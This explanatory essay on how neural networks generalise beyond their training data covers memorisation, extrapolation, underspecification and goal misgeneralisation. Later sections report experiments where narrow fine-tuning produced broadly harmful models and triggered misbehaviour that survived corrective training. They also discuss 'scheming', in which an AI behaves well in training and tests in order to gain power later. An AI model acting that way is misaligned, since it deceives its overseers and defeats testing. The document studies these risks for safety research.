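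In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when diffusion models start copying their training images. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. A network with 4 million parameters began generating good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began copying after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between those two times, it generated good new faces.

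Copying was still delayed in proportion to the size of the training set when every step used all the images, so the delay was not merely due to the network seeing each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues explain that the function that exactly minimises the training loss is very irregular, while gradient descent first learns a smooth approximation that hardly depends on the particular images. They derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network. Their face experiments used at most 16 million parameters and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but they also saw both timescales with Adam on synthetic data.

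Marion and Wu found that larger training sets also delayed copying on CIFAR-10, while larger networks started copying sooner. They think researchers have largely explained why large image generators do not memorise their training data. The generators may not memorise typical images, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data.

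The delay also gives a model time to learn general rules. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), Wang, Finn and Liu trained diffusion models on patterns of 36 black or white pixels, in which every group of pixels obeyed a parity rule. With groups of six, the models learned the rule when trained on about 4,000 or more examples, but memorised the examples first when trained on 2,000 or fewer. GPT-type language models also learned the rule and memorised examples at separate times.

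### Many passes over the same text

Language models may come closer to interpolation as fresh text runs short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimate that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. To study the effects of this shortage, they trained models with repeated passes over just 200 million tokens. Their 300-million-parameter model had 0.67 tokens per parameter, so by the estimate above it could have stored the whole corpus.

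Too many passes over the training data made predictions on new text worse. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) also found this in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, using 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

Fitting the training data closely is especially harmful when the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose four next tokens are equally likely, but the model has memorised one of them and gives it a probability of 0.99. It still picks the right token a quarter of the time, which is the best possible accuracy. But if it splits the remaining probability equally among the other three, its average loss on new text is 6.2 bits, compared with 2 bits if it gave all four the same probability.

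Kim, Kotha and colleagues prevented the damage with weight decay, which for the largest models had to be about 30 times stronger than usual. With this tuning, larger models kept improving. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds random masking of the training text to strong weight decay, and estimates that the benefit equals that of having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

A few passes do little harm. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four are nearly as good as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. They estimate the cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh text, as

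0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (extra passes) × P / (distinct tokens).

The penalty for making four passes over the training data was about 0.003 bits per byte with 20 distinct tokens per parameter, and about 0.03 with two. On a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers who stop at the best point therefore stop well before an exact fit, even when the model is large enough to reach one.

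### Which theorems apply to which stage

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that theories of interpolation address the wrong question about language models. They suggest assuming that a model has reached the lowest possible test loss, then asking how models with that loss can differ. The assumption is an idealisation, since larger models still reach lower losses, but it describes single-pass pretraining better than interpolation does.

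Classical bounds come closer to being useful for pretraining, because there are more training tokens than parameters. For a model with 10¹¹ parameters of 16 bits each, trained on 10¹³ independent tokens, the earlier bound for a finite list of functions limits the gap between training and true error rates to 0.24. But tokens in the same document are not independent. If the independent samples are instead 10¹⁰ documents, the bound is 7.4, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

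| Stage or model | Most relevant results | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on more text than the model can store | Limits on storage; classical bounds | Results about interpolating networks do not apply |
| Many passes over a small corpus | Fitting noise, weight decay, double descent | Most proofs concern regression |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset | Existence of exact fits, convergence, effect of the starting point | The exact formulas require near-linear training |
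| Image classifiers | All results on interpolating classifiers | No proof explains accuracy on photographs |
| Diffusion models | Time at which copying begins | The proof covers a simplified network |

Of the stages of building a language model, supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset is closest to the setting of these theorems. In linear models, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point, and fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model. If large models behave similarly, their responses to inputs outside the fine-tuning data depend heavily on pretraining. The theorems do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, because it has no fixed targets.

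## What does the fitted function do on inputs unlike the training data?

Far from its training data, a ReLU network's output is linear along any straight line, but the training examples may not determine the slope. Networks with equal scores on ordinary test data can therefore behave very differently on unusual inputs. Experiments with image classifiers and language models have confirmed this. The same problem is central to a dispute in AI alignment about what good behaviour in training implies for behaviour elsewhere.

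### Beyond the last bend

Along any straight line through input space, the graph of the output of a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width W has at most (W + 1)ᴸ straight pieces. Far enough along the line in either direction, the output therefore either stays constant or changes at a constant rate.

The networks f and g, which both fit the four corners of the square, show the two possibilities. f stays at 0 once the projection t passes 2.5, while g equals 3 − t once t passes 2. At t = 10, f is 0 and g is −7. At t = 1,000, f is still 0 and g is −997.

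If a classifier's output keeps rising at a constant rate away from the training data, its confidence keeps growing too. Suppose a two-class network's output, before the sigmoid, is 0 at the last bend and rises by 1 per unit of distance after that. Twenty units past the bend, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.999999998, even though the input is unlike anything in the training set.

### Starting weights that training leaves alone

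Part of the behaviour away from the data comes from the random starting weights. A unit in the first hidden layer computes wⱼ · x + bⱼ before applying the ReLU. Let sᵢⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with this total on example i. The gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ is then

Σᵢ sᵢⱼxᵢ,

a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in linear regression. So after training

wⱼ = (starting value of wⱼ) + Σᵢ cᵢⱼxᵢ

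for some numbers cᵢⱼ. If a direction v is perpendicular to every training input, wⱼ · v has not changed since the start. Moving an input along v therefore changes the first layer's totals by amounts that were random before training and still are.

A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on one example, (1, 0) with target 1, learns w₁ = 1 but never changes w₂, because x₂ is 0. Two runs that start with w₂ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.2 both fit the example exactly, but they predict 1.3 and 0.8 at (1, 1). The same thing happens with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. If black is coded as 0, the weights on those pixels keep their random initial values, so a white dot in the corner of a new image adds random amounts to the first layer's sums.

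Training can leave whole units unchanged in the same way. In the earlier family of fits to three points, the extra term c ReLU(x − 2) is zero at every training input, so gradient descent never changes c, and predictions beyond x = 2 still depend on its starting value.

When examples outnumber input dimensions, there may be no direction perpendicular to every example. But training is still slow in directions where the inputs hardly vary. In linear regression, if the inputs' mean squared component along a principal direction is λ, the error in the weight along that direction shrinks like e^(−2λs) over training time s. With λ = 0.0001, 82% of the initial error remains after 10,000 steps of size 0.1.

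Weight decay gradually removes these leftovers by pulling unused weights towards zero. Unlike gradient descent, Adam rescales each parameter's step, which can move the weights outside the span of the training inputs, as sign descent did in the earlier example. This replaces an arbitrary dependence on the starting point with a dependence on the choice of coordinates.

### How soon the output becomes linear

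Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the last bend is usually close enough to the training data for the straight stretch beyond it to matter. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on nonlinear functions, then fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs along directions leading away from the origin, outside the range of the training data. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation in the outputs, across different depths, widths, step sizes and batch sizes.

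They also proved a version for very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in the near-linear regime. At distance t from the origin, the slope along any direction is within order 1/t of its final value. This bound is more informative than the number of straight pieces, which doesn't show where the bends are.

Such networks cannot correctly extend most curves beyond the training data. Suppose a network has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues past x = 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of the curve at that point. At x = 3 it predicts 5, while the true value is 9. Xu and colleagues saw failures of this kind on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. Networks extended linear functions correctly, and with suitable training settings they also extended the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

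Even when the target function is linear, a network needs the right training data to learn it everywhere. If the examples are x = 1, 2 and 3 with targets 1, 2 and 3, the functions x, ReLU(x) and |x| all fit, but at x = −2 they give −2, 0 and 2. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. In principle, 2d examples are enough if they consist of one point and its opposite along each of d perpendicular directions. In experiments, the error outside the training data was small when the training inputs covered all directions, and much larger when some input coordinates were always positive or one was constant.

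Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If camels appear only in deserts in a photo collection, the training set is missing some combinations of features, such as a camel on grass.

Building a task's nonlinear steps into the architecture can help a network handle inputs unlike its training data. To find the shortest route to a place, we add each neighbouring place's own shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, then choose the smallest total. The addition is linear but choosing the smallest is not, so Xu and colleagues built that choice into a network that operates on graphs and left the fully connected parts to learn only the addition. With suitable training data, such networks could handle larger graphs and longer edges than they had seen. But the designer has to know which nonlinear step the task needs, or search for it.

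### Drift towards the average answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, for photographs and text, networks' outputs often moved towards the best constant prediction as inputs became less like the training data. Linear growth suggests that the networks would instead become extremely confident. The best constant prediction is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. It is the mean target under squared loss and the frequency of each class under cross-entropy, so a classifier trained with cross-entropy on ten equally common classes drifts towards 10% for each.

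They trained image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions. To measure how unusual a new dataset was, they trained a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model could do this, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the best constant. In one set of experiments, the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty rose on unusual inputs, so the drift is not simply all outputs shrinking towards zero.

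Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers. The weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions, and ordinary inputs produce hidden-layer outputs that lie largely along them. Unusual inputs produce outputs that match these directions less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. What remains comes mostly from the biases, which alone gave nearly the best constant prediction.

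This is consistent with the formula for large distances. A rotated digit is about as bright as an upright one, so it is unusual but not far from the origin, and the theoretical part of the paper limits inputs to length 1. If we multiplied the image's pixel values by a million, the linear growth would dominate unless the slope were zero.

The drift can be useful if the best constant answer is a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. This is less than 0, so a network whose predictions drift towards the averages will decline to answer. The method worked well in their tests, but they also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they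 do not know exactly when users can rely on the drift.

### Equal test scores and unequal stress tests

If the training data do not determine how a network behaves on other inputs, retraining the same network should sometimes change that behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this on a large scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that have nearly equal test error but behave differently in other ways. This definition also covers networks that do not fit their training data exactly.

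They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed between copies. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained network. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness in a model. Some tests used artificially damaged ImageNet photographs, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

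| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.3) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied between copies of ResNet-50 more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary test images was also a poor predictor of its scores on the damaged images. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. The figure for ordinary images rises to 24.5% if we count only the classes that both collections share.

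D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with language. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The test scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90, but how strongly the models associated professions with women or men varied widely. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

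They also studied two wide networks with fixed random hidden layers, whose output weights are the minimum-norm weights that fit the training data exactly. They proved that in the limit of large networks and training sets, both have the same test error. But someone who knows the first network's hidden layer can choose a small shift of all the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the second network. Equal test error therefore gives no assurance about how interpolating networks will handle such a shift. The shift is a worst case, though, and ordinary changes in the data may do less harm.

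Most of the spreads between copies in the table are small compared with the drop in average accuracy. On motion blur, for example, the average fell by 66 points and the standard deviation between copies was 0.7. So most of the failure was common to all copies, and choosing a better seed would not have fixed it.

### Why alignment researchers care

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods of AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems try to do what people want, work indirectly. Developers choose examples, or reward responses that people prefer, and training turns these into some internal computation. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs. The paper concludes that standard tests cannot give enough assurance about widely used general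 systems, and calls for a mathematical account of how data shape a network's internal structure.

They illustrate the danger with a result from Bayesian statistics, which weighs parameter settings by how well they explain the data. For N examples, the weight of a region of parameter space around a good solution is roughly e^(−F), with

F = Nℓ + κ log N.

Here ℓ is the solution's average training loss, and κ measures its complexity. The broader the region of low loss, the lower κ is. Suppose a complicated solution does what the developers intended and a simpler one does not. If the simpler one's loss is 0.001 higher and its κ is 5 lower, it has more weight until N reaches about 54,500.

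If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term cancels and only complexity matters. The odds in favour of the simpler solution grow roughly like N⁵, because more data require a more precise fit, and a broad region is less affected by that requirement. In this calculation, more examples of the same kind would make the problem worse. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling, so the formula is only a guide to what training might do.

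### The agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a well-known example of such a failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. In the tests, the coin was somewhere else. The character still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

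"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, just as f and g have the same loss on the four corners. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue the wrong goal. They consider this more dangerous than an agent that simply stops functioning, because a capable agent can do more damage.

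This failure can be hard to see from accuracy figures. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin and chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

In this game, the agent became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test time.

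In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on the network's own bias.

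Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the wrong goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one. The coin experiment fits this, since an agent can move right without recognising coins. But these agents were small and specialised, and saying they had goals adds little to a description of what they did.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a failure that is harder to anticipate, which Betley and colleagues found in large language models the same year. They fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational.

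Owain Evans, whose team discovered this effect, described a later experiment in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a favourite composer. Each fact applied to many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. Filtering out harmful examples would not have prevented this, because no single example was harmful.

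Another experiment trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few poisonous ones, and every poisonous recipe contained fish or seafood. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this, since few testers would mention the sea. Evans's team also tried adding good data and correcting the model with further training. The model then looked almost entirely normal in standard tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training examples.

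The model could fit the fine-tuning data in the code experiment in at least two ways. It could write insecure code and otherwise behave well, or it could become malicious in general. Evans thinks the second is more probable given what the model learned in pretraining, because text by generally malicious people is common, while a writer malicious only about Python code would be very strange. He adds that there is no full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours.

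A linear model shows how fitting one new example can change the outputs on others. Suppose x₁ is a feature that only coding requests have, x₂ is a feature that all requests share, and fine-tuning has to raise the output on one coding request by 10. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to that request's features. If its features (x₁, x₂) are (1, 3), the weights change by (1, 3), and the output on an unrelated request with features (0, 3) rises by 9. If they are (3, 1), the weights change by (3, 1), and the output on an unrelated request with features (0, 1) rises by only 1. Both updates fit the new target exactly. The side effects depend on how strongly the pretrained model represents the coding request through features shared with other requests.

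Studying models' internal states may get around the limits of testing. Evans told Qureshi that language models trained to describe another model's hidden activity can recover information the other model conceals, but also make up explanations. He was less optimistic that they could find a harmful behaviour whose trigger is absent from the input.

### The counting argument for scheming

The problem is hardest when an AI system performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AI systems, which Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls "scheming". Such a system would score well on every training example and on every test it could recognise as a test.

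The report discusses a counting argument for expecting this:

1. A system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training.
2. A scheming system can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves all of them.
3. So more of the possible systems with high reward are schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think that training avoids them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods.

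Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning falsely predicts that training should produce a network that overfits. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while those that overfit may do anything on new inputs, so by this reasoning there are "more" networks that overfit.

One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^(430,096,561) functions fit all the examples. A function drawn at random from these would be right on about 0.005% of new problems. Trained networks do far better, even though networks that overfit also exist and researchers have deliberately trained some.

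Belrose and Pope fault the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Without that rule, they argue, we can't infer which kind of system training will produce from the fact that one kind is more numerous. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Functions, parameters and algorithms

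Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the discussion of the essay that its argument should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Counting every function equally predicts overfitting, he argued, so it is a poor model of neural networks. A simple function can have vastly more programs or parameter settings than a complicated one. For example, a program for a straight line leaves many bits free, and each way of filling them gives another program for the same line.

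The earlier bound for random interpolating networks makes this precise. Suppose one parameter setting in 2⁵⁰ computes the true rule in a two-class problem, and all the others label each example as if by coin flip. After 200 examples, a fraction of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the others still fit, so settings that compute the true rule outnumber them by about 2¹⁵⁰ to 1. This ratio doesn't depend on how many functions fit the examples. With a million possible inputs, 2^(999,800) functions do, and only one of those functions is right.

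The choice of what to count matters outside machine learning too. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we say how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

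So the parody works against anyone who treats all functions, or all goals, as equally likely. Hubinger denied ever doing so. Belrose answered that Hubinger's alternatives are no better founded. Hubinger's examples came from idealised theories about programs of varying length, while training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size. The claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than honest systems is a factual one and could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that the counting should be done in real parameter space and that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively. He added that he had no airtight mathematical argument for scheming and had come to expect more from experiments.

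Carlsmith's reply doesn't depend on what we count. He imagines that Bob is eating out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he chooses a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he played golf last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about where he eats. In the same way, he argues, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before seeing the evidence, and learning that it rarely happens need not make scheming improbable.

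To draw that conclusion, we would have to name a property that training favours and that schemers lack. Simplicity may not qualify, although it is the obvious candidate, because a scheming system might be simple too. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that leaving a system's goal to chance takes very little specification, so a preference for simplicity and a count of possible goals can support the same conclusion. Belrose and Pope, however, argue that scheming requires long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, both of which are hard for networks to learn. Carlsmith also gives weight to the burden of the extra reasoning. Byrnes answers that the argument concerns systems that can already plan and deceive, so the difficulty of acquiring those abilities is no longer an objection.

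### What results about exact fits contribute

The results on interpolation settle one part of this dispute in favour of the objection to counting functions. Even if most functions that fit the training data are wrong, it doesn't follow that training will find a wrong one. The bound for random interpolating networks shows why, and the 16-image experiments confirm it.

But the same results cannot show that scheming is unlikely. In the calculation above, wrong functions become unlikely only because each new training example removes the networks that get it wrong. A scheming system gets the training examples right by definition. Suppose settings that produce schemers fill 2⁻³⁰⁰ of parameter space, settings that produce honest systems fill 2⁻³¹⁰, and both always behave correctly on the training source. A random choice among the settings that fit is then 1,024 times as likely to produce a schemer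 as an honest system, however many examples there are. If the volumes are swapped, the odds are reversed. Nobody knows the real figures, and existing estimates of volume are far too crude to provide them.

Training also doesn't necessarily reach solutions in proportion to their volume. The experiments with bad starting points showed that where training starts can matter a lot, and fine-tuning always starts from a pretrained model. Carlsmith notes that two of his report's arguments for scheming depend on the path that training takes, which a count of end points leaves out. Evidence about what pretrained models already contain, such as the persona experiments, therefore seems more relevant than any count of end points.

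The coin experiment is encouraging because a few well-chosen examples ruled out the unwanted rule. One participant in the discussion observed that a huge number of odd rules would have fitted the levels with randomly placed coins, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. But this worked because the experimenters knew which two rules to separate and could build levels in which they differed. Separating a scheming system from an honest one would require training situations in which the schemer expects to get away with misbehaving. If the schemer recognises such a situation as part of its training, it will behave well there too.
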